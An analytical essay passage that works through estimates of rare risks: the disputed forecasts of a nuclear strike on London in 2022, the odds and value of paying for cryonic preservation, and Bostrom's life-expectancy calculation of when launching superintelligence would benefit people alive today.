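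| Event | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| No escape beforehand | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death, in micromorts | 24 | 370 | 15 |

For the first step, Scoblic started from conventional war, because NATO and Russia have a long history of confrontations that stopped short of it. He gave a 5% chance of such a war within a year and a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, for a combined risk of 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. He also questioned Samotsvety's reasons for optimism. The group had cited new methods of de-escalation since the Cold War, but the link led to a page about the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Since then, several arms-control treaties between the two countries had collapsed.

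Scoblic objected mainly to the 18%, which implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would stop before it reached London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war. Russian doctrine includes administrative and political centres among its targets, and London is the capital of a nuclear power. Scoblic thought 50% would be a reasonable answer given how little evidence there is. He raised his estimate to 65% partly because military practitioners are pessimistic. In 2018, the head of US Strategic Command said that its annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

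Two of the forecasters replied that most of the gap came from two steps. The first was the chance of getting out of London. They had in mind readers who would leave at an early warning sign, while Scoblic was imagining people who tried to leave after a nuclear war had begun in Europe, when the roads would be full. This difference accounts for a factor of nearly three.

The second was the starting estimate for the probability of a nuclear exchange. Both sides had cited an analysis by Luisa Rodríguez, who averaged other people's estimates and got 0.38% a year. The forecasters pointed out that the geometric mean of the odds in her sample was 0.13%, and thought that a lower starting point could reduce Scoblic's estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic accepted that this would lower his figure a bit. He also agreed that people who left at an early trigger would have a better chance of escape,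 but doubted that many would leave, or would stay away for months.

Together, these two changes don't quite bridge the order of magnitude, although the forecasters claimed they did. Using Samotsvety's values for the first and third steps in Scoblic's chain lowers his estimate from 370 to 85 micromorts, which is still 3.6 times the group's. The rest of the difference comes from their differing estimates of the chance that a weapon hits London.

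The two sides argued about that step but did not agree on a number. The forecasters denied that ignorance justifies a 50% estimate. They listed four ways a nuclear exchange might go: a single accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, and escalation to cities such as London. They argued that someone with no idea which was most likely should give each 25%, and that the actual probability of escalation to cities should be lower because both sides in the war would want to avoid losing their capitals.

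Scoblic answered that the 25% depends on how one lists the outcomes. The list could just as well have separate entries for a war confined to one battlefield, to one region, to Ukraine, and to Ukraine and its neighbours. Together with a single accident and escalation to cities, that makes six outcomes, so the chance of escalation falls to 17% even though nobody has learned anything about the war. He is right that counting outcomes can't settle the probability, but the same objection applies to his 50%, which comes from a list of only two outcomes.

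### The value of a plan to leave

Unlike the other steps, the third depends partly on what the person decides to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the same chain in *Ukraine Post #8*, thought the group's 25% was fair for someone who would leave as soon as NATO and Russia started fighting, and Scoblic's 70% for someone who would wait for the first nuclear explosion. He used 50% as a compromise. His estimate for the next month was 100 micromorts, between the other two estimates. He found this reassuring, but also suspected that he had been looking for a conclusion that sounded reasonable.

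Londoners therefore had a third option, which was to stay but decide in advance to leave at an early sign. By the group's estimates, a person who would stay in London through anything faces 94 micromorts and loses 41 hours of life on average. Planning to leave at an early sign reduces the average loss to ten hours. The plan requires almost nothing until the sign appears, and leaving immediately would save only the remaining ten hours, so the plan is the better trade-off.

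The next table shows the expected loss from staying for the month at different risks and lifespans. It does not adjust for life after a nuclear war.

| Risk in micromorts | 50 years left | 1,400 years left | 10,000 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (lowest after dropping extremes) | 3 hours | 4 days | 26 days |
| 24 (Samotsvety) | 10.5 hours | 12 days | 88 days |
| 61 (highest after dropping extremes) | 27 hours | 31 days | 7 months |
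| 370 (Scoblic) | 7 days | 6 months | 3.7 years |

Assuming an ordinary lifespan, whether leaving is worthwhile for people who would lose between ten hours and a week by doing so depends on which probability estimate they use. Most people with jobs probably fall in that range.

Scoblic also objected to expressing the risk of nuclear war in micromorts and lost hours, which makes it seem about as serious as a short daily nap. He accepted that such units help people compare personal risks, but worried that policymakers would either dismiss them or conclude that they could ignore the danger. His objection applies to anyone who uses the ten-hour figure to judge how much governments should do to prevent nuclear war, because it leaves out everyone else who would die and everything that would happen afterwards. The objection doesn't affect one person's calculation of whether to leave.

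### The October update

In October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) published new forecasts from seven people. They gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine within another month, and, if it did, a 14% chance that a weapon would hit London in the month after that. The chance of all three happening is the product, 0.019%, compared with 0.012% in March.

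Individual forecasters' answers varied widely around these averages. They ranged from 0.1% to 27% on the first question and from 0.001% to 30% on the second. On the third, one forecaster gave 0.2% and another gave 99.85%.

Samotsvety estimated that a reader would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life by staying in London for the next one to three months. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is a risk of roughly 5 to 680 micromorts. The group got this range by mixing two calculations, one from the full spread of the forecasts and another from the combined forecasts. Sempere said he would personally use the second, but it was "hard to say why".

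The group warned that its estimate depended on a series of choices about method that others might reasonably have made differently. It still thought that most readers would lose more by leaving than by staying, though the difference was now smaller. It advised leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On the October forecasts, the chance of a strike on London would then be 2.5% × 14%, or about 0.36%. With the March figures for escape and death, that is a risk of about 700 micromorts, or an expected loss of about 13 days from a remaining life of 50 years.

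The forecasters also checked their chain by directly estimating the chance of a strike on London in October. Their combined estimate was 0.066%, more than three times the product of the steps. It should have been lower, because the chain covers up to three months and the direct estimate covered only one. The direct estimate included routes to war that don't begin with a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but the forecasters put the chance of a strike by those routes at only 0.006%. Sempere considered a threefold discrepancy fairly normal for events with a probability below 1%.

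Mistakes added to the uncertainty. The group corrected its published figures after finding an error in how it had combined the forecasts. The corrected update also misquotes Scoblic. It presents his 5% chance of a conventional war within a year as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, and so attributes to him a 3.2% chance of a strike on London. His own numbers imply about 0.07%, which is nearly fifty times lower.

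### Why the evidence never settles it

No nuclear weapon hit London, but that is almost no evidence of who was right. In March, Samotsvety gave London a 99.99% chance of escaping a strike that month, and Scoblic gave it 99.93%. If every month were as dangerous as that one, Samotsvety would expect a strike about once in 690 years and Scoblic about once in 120, so it would take centuries of such months to tell from results alone which forecast was better.

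A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten about a common event finds out quickly, but estimates for rare events depend much more on how people think about them and even on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very small probability as zero but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it.

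The institute found an example in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included subject experts and superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters, 5% among graduates and 6% among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38%, 2% and 3%.

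The institute then resurveyed members of the same public sample, giving them examples of low probabilities and asking for odds instead of percentages. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader pointed out that the estimates had dropped by about six orders of magnitude. A drop of that size turns 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. For a person with 50 years left, an immediate 5% risk of death reduces life expectancy by two and a half years, while a risk of 1 in 20 million reduces it by 79 seconds.

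The experiment doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth, or even what people really believed. It also changed both the answer format and the examples. The new format may have made very small numbers easier to express, since a probability below 1% needs decimals when written as a percentage. But the examples may also have affected the answers by suggesting what a small risk looks like. An experiment that varied the format and the examples separately could measure the effect of each.

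Odds are also not necessarily the more accurate format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing risks written as "1 in x" may be misled by the size of x and think that 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. People who misread odds this way may also make mistakes when they give their own estimates as odds.

Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time, so the format should affect them less. In the same online discussion, one commenter replied that the effect could still be large, since a format change that lowered their estimates by only three orders of magnitude would transform the results. Another said that there had been very little research on how forecasters handle low probabilities, and that the institute had begun a project on it.

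### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Arguments that produce extremely small probabilities raise a different problem. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss physicists' arguments that a particle collider had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. They point out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. Its theory might be mistaken, its model might omit something, or the calculation might contain an error.

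Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the argument's result multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second covers the possibility that it isn't. Suppose that a safety analysis gives a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, that one such analysis in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in a thousand. The second term is then 1 in a million, a thousand times larger than the analysis's estimate. Making the analysis more precise would therefore hardly change the total, but checking it for mistakes could change it a great deal.

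The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. A flaw in the argument is not evidence of danger, and we can't use the failed analysis to estimate this probability. Someone who picks a large number for it can make any risk look alarming. The estimate has to be based on something else, such as historical experience or another person's independent analysis.

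The lowest forecaster in March put the risk for London at 0.0001 micromorts, or 1 in 10 billion. If there is even a 1% chance that this person's reasoning is wrong and the group's 24 micromorts is right, the risk is at least 0.24 micromorts, or 2,400 times higher. Nobody who takes the other forecasters seriously can be certain enough to accept the original figure, which is a good reason to leave it out of the average.

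The same allowance has much less effect on the 24 micromorts. If there is a 10% chance that the group was wrong and Scoblic was right, the risk rises to 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 370, or about 59 micromorts. A person with 50 years left would lose an expected 26 hours of life by staying, so they should still stay if leaving would take 100 hours. They should leave only if they think it is at least 59% likely that Scoblic was right. A person who could expect to live 1,400 years even after a nuclear war should leave whether they believe the group or Scoblic.

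## Paying for cryonic preservation

Someone deciding whether to pay for cryonics can easily find out the price, but has to guess both the chance of revival and the length of the life that would follow.

After a doctor declares a patient dead, a cryonics team cools the body, replaces the blood with chemicals that limit ice formation, and stores the body in liquid nitrogen. Customers hope that future technology will repair the damage and cure whatever killed them, or copy the contents of their brains into a computer. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person. Fortune (2024) reported that around 500 people had been frozen.

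*The Total Cost of Biostasis*, an essay comparing the main organisations' 2025 prices, shows that much of the difference depends on whether a standby team is included. The team waits near a dying patient and starts cooling as soon as the law allows. The table adds two prices from the organisations' own publications, Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* and Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services*.

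| Organisation | Procedure | Price | Standby or response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | Whole body | $220,000 | Included |
| Alcor | Head only | $80,000 (2022) | Included |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | Whole body | $235,000 | Included |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | Brain only | $88,000 | Included |
| Cryonics Institute | Whole body | $28,000 to $35,000 | Not included |
| Cryonics Institute | Whole body, with an outside team | $106,000 to $113,000 | Included |
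| Sparks Brain Preservation | Brain only, by chemical fixation | $45,000 | Included |

Most organisations also charge membership dues. Tomorrow Biostasis charges €50 a month. Alcor's dues rise with age, and a 45-year-old pays $675 a year. Many members cover the main fee with life insurance.

### Multiplying the steps

People usually estimate the chance of revival with the method Samotsvety used for London. They list everything that has to happen, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities.

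In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2011) listed 31 ways cryonics could fail: 13 in getting frozen, seven in staying frozen, ten in revival, and one for anything else. A customer might make a mistake in the paperwork, die too suddenly for the cryonics team to arrive, develop Alzheimer's disease, or have relatives who block the procedure. Freezing might destroy whatever stores memory and personality. Later, a war might kill everyone, society might collapse, a government might outlaw cryonics, or the company might go bankrupt or let the body thaw. At the revival stage, reading the brain and running it as a simulation might be impossible, illegal or too expensive, or there might be nobody who wants to do it.

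Kaufman thought he would pay at most $10,000 a year for cryonics if revival were certain. Membership and insurance would cost him about $300 a year, so he needed at least a 3% chance of revival to justify paying. The values he suggested gave a chance of about 0.2%, according to a summary that the blogger niplav quotes in *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*. At those odds, he should have been willing to pay only $20 a year.

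He also collected estimates from other people who had worked through the steps, and these ranged from 1 in 4 to 1 in 435. A spreadsheet that niplav cites lists seven estimates that range even more widely, from 0.04% to 29%. Modest disagreements about each step can produce differences this large, as the next table shows.

| Chance of success at each step | Ten steps | 31 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 20% |
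| 90% | 35% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1 in 7.5 million |

On a list as long as Kaufman's, overall odds of 1 in 4 require an average success rate of about 96% per step, and odds of 1 in 435 require about 82%. Few people could say with any confidence whether, for example, the chance that a hospital will let the cryonics team in is 96% or 82%.

Changing a single step has a much smaller effect. Kaufman first put the chance that the company would accidentally thaw his body at 40%, then cut it to 5% after a reader pointed out that frozen bodies stay cold for a long time without perfect refrigeration. This raised his overall chance of success by 58%. To change the overall chance by a factor of 100, someone has to be consistently more optimistic or pessimistic across the list, or give one step almost no chance of succeeding.

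### Whether long lists give answers that are too low

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and cryonics advocate, puts the chance of success far higher in *Will Cryonics Work?*, at 85% or more, but only if society avoids collapse, the patient is preserved reasonably well, and engineers develop machines that can repair tissue molecule by molecule. If those conditions hold, he sees dementia before death as the main remaining risk and estimates it at about 10%.

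To estimate a real customer's odds, we have to multiply Merkle's estimate by the chance that all three of his conditions hold. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the result is 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11%. Merkle may therefore disagree much less than he seems to with someone who gives cryonics a 10% chance. Much of their disagreement would be about the conditions, for which he offers few numbers.

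Merkle also warns that multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give too low an answer, because the steps are correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that civilisation survives, a 60% chance that the cryonics company survives, and a 50% chance that the resources for revival are available. Multiplying these gives 24%. But if the company survives, civilisation must have survived too, and the resources are probably available. If the chance of having the resources is 80% in that case, the correct answer is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

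Critics of long lists call this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman's method avoids it in principle, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In practice, it is hard to imagine that so much has already gone well. His estimate of whether anyone will run his brain as a simulation, for example, assumes that someone has already kept it frozen for decades and paid to extract its contents. The remaining steps should then be very likely, but people hesitate to write 99%. Using 90% instead for each of ten steps lowers the combined probability from about 90% to about 35%.

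A list can also leave out alternative routes to success. Kaufman's list requires revival as a simulation, but Merkle expects doctors to repair the original brain. If each method independently had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 36%. Similarly, one company's bankruptcy need not end preservation if another company takes over its patients.

The opposite error is to leave out ways to fail. If the list omits a necessary step with an 80% chance of success, the estimate is 25% too high, and several such omissions could make it many times too high. Kaufman added an "other" entry to each stage for this reason, but he could only guess its probability. People who make these lists may also be unusually optimistic. In a 2012 survey that niplav cites, LessWrong readers gave cryonics an average 18% chance of working.

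Estimates of the odds of revival depend heavily on the question asked. On the forecasting site Metaculus, niplav found a median forecast of 16% that any person preserved for at least a year would be revived before 2050, but only 2% that someone who died and was frozen today would be revived. The 2050 deadline should make the first event less likely, but that event requires only one revival, possibly of someone preserved by a better method.

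Some early steps have observable results. R. Michael Perry, a longtime Alcor employee, estimated in 1989 that cryonics had a 13% to 77% chance of success. In April 2026, a vehicle struck him, and he died in intensive care the next morning while Alcor's team stood by. The team took him for preservation immediately, according to the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group. An estimate for Perry no longer needs to include the risk of dying where nobody could reach him. With enough such cases, organisations could measure how often members are preserved promptly, but the odds of the later steps would still be guesses.

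### What experts think a preserved brain retains

Surveys provide some evidence about one important step, whether a preserved brain still contains its owner's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain successfully preserved by chemical fixation and deep cooling would retain enough information to "theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41%.

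The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median falls between the two clusters and poorly represents what a typical neuroscientist thinks. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the other invited neuroscientists responded. One of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory.

The question also concerned a laboratory animal preserved under ideal conditions. Human patients usually go without blood flow for some time before the procedure, and most cryonics companies don't use the same chemical fixation. Recovering some memories is a weaker result than recovering a person. When the researchers asked whether someone could in theory use such a brain to build a digital copy that reproduced the animal's long-term memory, the median answer was 40%.

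The same three researchers then surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). The survey described a patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with its structure intact. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain retained enough memory and personality for revival to be possible one day.

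There is some direct evidence that memory can survive a pause in brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, cites patients whose brains become electrically silent during deep-cooling surgery and who wake with their memories and personalities largely unchanged. It also cites roundworms that kept a learned behaviour after freezing and revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which one of the worm experimenters co-wrote, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the worm result. The worm also has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

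If someone accepts the 40% median for a digital copy, their total chance of revival by that method can't exceed 40%, because every other step can only reduce it. Moving from the cluster of neuroscientists at 10% to the one at 75% changes the total by a factor of 7.5. Disagreement about this step, which has the most expert evidence, is therefore too small to account for the hundredfold range in Kaufman's collection.

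### From a chance of revival to a dollar value

To decide whether signing up is worth the money, niplav modelled an Alcor member who lives outside the United States and pays for head-only preservation. The model starts with a 5% chance of revival. The estimates and forecasts niplav gathered averaged about 13%. niplav adjusted this to roughly 10% for a young or middle-aged person, then halved it to allow for overconfidence and for the number of estimates that came from supporters of cryonics.

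The method of averaging matters here too. The ordinary average of the seven estimates in the spreadsheet is 10.6%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds, as Samotsvety did for London, gives 2.2%.

For the length of a revived life, niplav took 4,260 years, the average of three estimates: 8,938, 2,850 and about 1,000. The highest is the Polstats figure for a world where only accidents and injuries kill, and it supplies 70% of the total. Each year is worth $50,000, a common standard for deciding whether a medical treatment is worth covering. The model applies no discount to later years and counts 1,000 extra years as 1,000 times as valuable as one. With a 90% chance that a member who dies actually gets preserved, the main inputs give

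0.9 × 0.05 × 4,260 × $50,000 = $9.6 million.

The headline result for a 20-year-old is much lower, at $848,035 after subtracting costs of about $113,000. Before costs, the expected benefit is about $961,000, a tenth of the simple product. A factor of about 65% accounts for brain damage from common causes of death, and the risk of human extinction removes nearly half of what is left. The largest reduction comes from niplav's assumption, admittedly somewhat arbitrary, that medicine will end death from ageing in 2080. A 20-year-old has only about a 30% chance of dying before then, and in the model, preservation has no value for anyone who survives until that date. A 40-year-old is much more likely to need preservation, so signing up is worth $3.0 million to them.

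The benefit is proportional to the chance of revival, so signing up remains worthwhile for the 20-year-old as long as that chance is above about 0.6%, roughly an eighth of the assumed 5%.

The model also compares signing up now with waiting. Because niplav assumes that 5% of would-be customers lose interest each year, signing up immediately has the highest value. But the published code adds the risk of extinction to a person's chance of living long enough to sign up, instead of subtracting it. This gives a 20-year-old a 104% chance of reaching 40. The mistake inflates the value of waiting but doesn't affect the headline figure, which assumes immediate sign-up.

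To represent a critic of cryonics, niplav reran the model with a 1% chance of revival, a 60% chance of preservation and 50 years of life afterwards. Signing up then had a negative expected value at every age. Most of the change comes from the shorter lifespan. With the critic's two probabilities but the original 4,260 years, the expected benefit for a 20-year-old is about $128,000, still slightly more than the cost. If the original probabilities are kept and only the lifespan is cut to 50 years, the benefit is $112,500, slightly less than the cost, even before the model's other reductions.

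### Revived lives of 50, 1,000 and 100,000 years

A simpler calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on lifespan. Let p be the overall chance that paying for cryonics leads to revival, and L the number of years lived afterwards. At niplav's prices, signing up is worthwhile if p × L × $50,000 exceeds $113,000. The break-even chance is therefore 2.26/L.

The table applies this to two values of p. The first is 5%, with no further reductions. The second is 0.45%, because all the reductions in niplav's model together leave a 20-year-old with the equivalent of a 0.45% chance of living the full 4,260 years.

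| Years after revival | Expected benefit at 5% | Expected benefit at 0.45% | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $125,000 | $11,000 | 4.5%, or 1 in 22 |
| 1,000 | $2.5 million | $225,000 | 0.23%, or 1 in 440 |
| 4,260 | $10.7 million | $960,000 | 0.053%, or 1 in 1,900 |
| 100,000 | $250 million | $22.5 million | 0.0023%, or 1 in 44,000 |

A 5% chance of revival barely justifies the price if the revived life lasts 50 years. If it lasts 1,000 years, even the lowest estimate Kaufman collected, 1 in 435, is just high enough. For anyone whose estimate lies between 0.23% and 4.5%, the longer life justifies the price but the shorter one doesn't. At 100,000 years, the list of steps hardly affects the decision, because all the estimates in niplav's spreadsheet are well above the break-even chance.

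Changing the price has a much smaller effect than changing the assumed lifespan from 50 years to 100,000, a factor of 2,000. Whole-body preservation at Alcor or Tomorrow Biostasis costs about twice as much as niplav assumed, which roughly doubles the chance of success needed to break even. The Cryonics Institute's $28,000 fee would cut that chance to a quarter of niplav's figure, but without a standby team good preservation is probably less likely. The cost to a young customer is smaller than it looks, because $90,000 of the $113,000 is due only at death. At a 3% return after inflation, about $16,000 invested at age 20 would grow to $90,000 by age 78.

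As with driving, discounting can remove the dependence on lifespan. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2009 calculation niplav quotes, valued each year at $100,000, discounted the years after revival at 2%, and halved the result because he would only partly identify with the revived person. At 2%, an endless life counts as 50 years, so a 5% chance of revival is worth

0.05 × 0.5 × 50 × $100,000 = $125,000.

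This equals the benefit in the first row of the table, where the revived person lives only 50 years and there is no discount.

Kaufman's rule also doesn't depend on how long a revived person would live, because he started from the most he would pay for certain revival. He recognised that a revived person might live for millennia, but thought such a long life much less likely than revival itself.

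### Leaving out lives of billions of years

In the main model, niplav excludes futures in which revived people live for billions or trillions of years, both to be conservative and to avoid Pascal's mugging. In that kind of argument, a tiny chance of an enormous reward justifies almost any price. According to niplav, including such lives would only strengthen the case for signing up.

Leaving out the longest lives is reasonable caution for someone who accepts niplav's other inputs, because signing up is worth the cost in the model even without them. For someone who rejects those inputs, the longest lives can change the result. If each year is worth $50,000, a billion-year life would justify the $113,000 cost even at a probability of 1 in 440 million, and very few critics could rule it out with that much confidence. Their refusal to pay therefore depends on leaving out such lives or giving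 the later years much less value.

The omission also affects how much a person should be willing to pay. A one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years adds 1,000 expected years, worth $50 million, or about 50 times the total benefit in niplav's model for a 20-year-old. If the calculation includes that chance, the condition of the brain and the survival of the company matter only because they affect the chance of an extremely long life.

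The claim that longer lives can only strengthen the case also assumes that those lives would be good. The bad futures niplav considers include one where an automated system revives people merely to fulfil a contract and leaves them unbearably bored, and one where a malevolent superintelligence tortures copies of their minds. These seem highly unlikely to niplav, who argues that most bad futures would include no revival at all. But anyone who counts billion-year lives because they are possible should count the bad ones too. If a good life of that length has a one in a million chance and an equally bad one has a two in a million chance, including both lowers the expected value by $50 million.

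A separate Monte Carlo simulation by niplav allows for years of negative value and much longer lives. Signing up at 20 has an average value of $18 million but a median of about −$100,000, because in most runs medicine ends ageing before the customer needs preservation. The 90% range is roughly −$2.2 million to $58 million. The most extreme results were −$39 billion and $20 billion, though niplav notes that these change greatly each time the simulation is repeated. In 10,000 runs, a single result of −$39 billion would lower the average by $3.9 million.

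The lifespans in the simulation follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, with a median of about 1,300 years and an average of 32,000. With that median and average, the longest 5% of lives last more than about 80,000 years and account for roughly 80% of the expected years, so the simulation gives most of the weight to lives far longer than the 4,260 years in the main model.

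A limit on lifespan can reflect a belief about what is possible or a judgement about what is valuable, and each requires a different calculation. If billion-year lives are merely unlikely, the calculation should include them at a low probability. If their later years are worth less, the value per year should fall as life gets longer. The main model does neither, since it values the 4,000th year as much as the first and excludes the longest lives altogether. Someone who doesn't want to act on tiny probabilities can set a minimum probability instead. A minimum of one in a million would include a 0.45% chance of 1,000 more years but exclude a 1 in 440 million chance of a billion years.

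## Launching superintelligence now or later: Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Someone who pays for cryonics risks only their own money, but launching a superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the gamble, or give them far longer lives. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about human extinction, asks when a launch would be best for the people alive today.

Bostrom compares the decision to surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may be right to accept a dangerous operation because the disease will otherwise kill them, but may also be right to wait if surgeons are getting better. A world without superintelligence is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day.

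His analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He left the interests of future generations to later work, which he admits "might never get done". He also set aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Why the threshold is 97%

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes they would have 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching now then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

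(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general form is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

Here m0 is the annual death risk without superintelligence, m1 is the annual death risk after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula gives a threshold of 97.1%. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. A tenfold increase in lifespan after the launch would raise the threshold by the same amount as a tenfold improvement in quality.

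The next table shows the threshold for other lifespans. The last column applies a 3% discount rate to the same death risks.

| Average years after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching is better, no discounting | The same at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 60% | 27.3% |
| 400 | 90% | 40.9% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| 14,000 | 99.7% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.96% | 45.4% |
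| Endless | 100% | 45.5% |

The threshold levels off because a probability can't exceed 100%. Increasing the assumed years of life from 60 to 400 raises the threshold by 57 percentage points, while increasing them from 1,400 to 100,000 raises it by less than three. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative, and some readers thought it arbitrary, but a much larger number would hardly change the threshold.

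A longer lifespan still lowers the minimum chance of success that would justify launching, which is 40/L for a lifespan of L years. That minimum is 2.9% at 1,400 years and 0.29% at 14,000. The difference matters only to people who think the chance of success is that low. They may include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom is answering. In cryonics, by contrast, whether paying is worthwhile often depends on the assumed lifespan.

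### Discounting and diminishing value

Discounting lowers the threshold far more than extra millennia raise it. At a 3% discount rate, the formula used earlier for driving, 1/(δ + m), gives 18.2 years for life without superintelligence (1/(0.03 + 0.025)) and 32.6 years for life with it. The threshold is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44%. Even an endless life would raise it only to about 45%.

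The 44% threshold agrees with Bostrom's tables, though it does not appear in his paper. At a 3% discount rate and with no prospect of making AI safer, the best choice in those tables is to launch when the risk is 20% and never to launch when it is 50%. He also tries discount rates of 1.5% and 5%, for which the same arithmetic gives thresholds of 61% and 32%.

Discounting also makes the threshold depend on when people would otherwise die. The 18.2-year figure is based on everyone facing the same 2.5% risk of death every year, so many die soon and some live for more than a century. If everyone instead lived exactly 40 more years, those years would count as 23.3, and the threshold would fall from 44% to 28%. Without discounting, both assumptions give the same threshold.

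Discounting would also make people of different ages disagree much more. According to American life tables, a 20-year-old can expect about 60 more years and an 80-year-old about nine. Without discounting, both should accept a risk above 95%. At a 3% discount rate, treating those averages as fixed lifespans, the 20-year-old should refuse any risk above about 15%, while the 80-year-old should accept up to about 75%. Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch, and adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner.

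Extra years may also be worth less the longer a life already is. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. To model this, he values x years at

x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is a curvature parameter. At γ = 0, every year is worth the same. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need a 60% chance of winning before accepting the coin flip.

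This reduces the threshold much less than discounting does. At γ = 0.26, 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the threshold falls from 97% to 93%. A γ of about 0.8 would lower it to 50%. At γ = 1 or above, the value of a life falls without limit as its length approaches zero, so no chance of a longer life could justify any risk of immediate death. The estimates behind 0.26 come from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve applies to lives that last for centuries.

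### How long to wait for safer AI

These thresholds compare launching immediately with never launching. Most people who want to slow AI down would prefer to launch later, when it is safer, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is p0 today and safety research reduces it by a fraction g every year. Its continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt). Without discounting, a person's life expectancy if the launch happens at time t is

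E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term is the average number of years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the average lifespan afterwards. Maximising E(t), and allowing for a discount rate δ, gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + δ + r).

If the risk is already below p*, launching immediately is best. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting. Waiting one year reduces the risk by five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk is down to 18.6%, and waiting another year would lose as much as it gained.

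Assuming that life after the launch is endless barely changes this answer either, shortening the best delay from 9.4 years to 9.1. If that life lasted only 60 years, the best delay would be 19.5 years, because people who died waiting would lose less.

The following table gives Bostrom's best delays for several starting risks. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Risk today and yearly reduction | Counting years only | With a 3% discount rate | If later life is twice as good | With γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch in the γ = 0.26 case |
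|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, reduced by 10% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 5.0% |
| 20%, reduced by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, reduced by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, reduced by 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50%, no reduction | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now | 50% |
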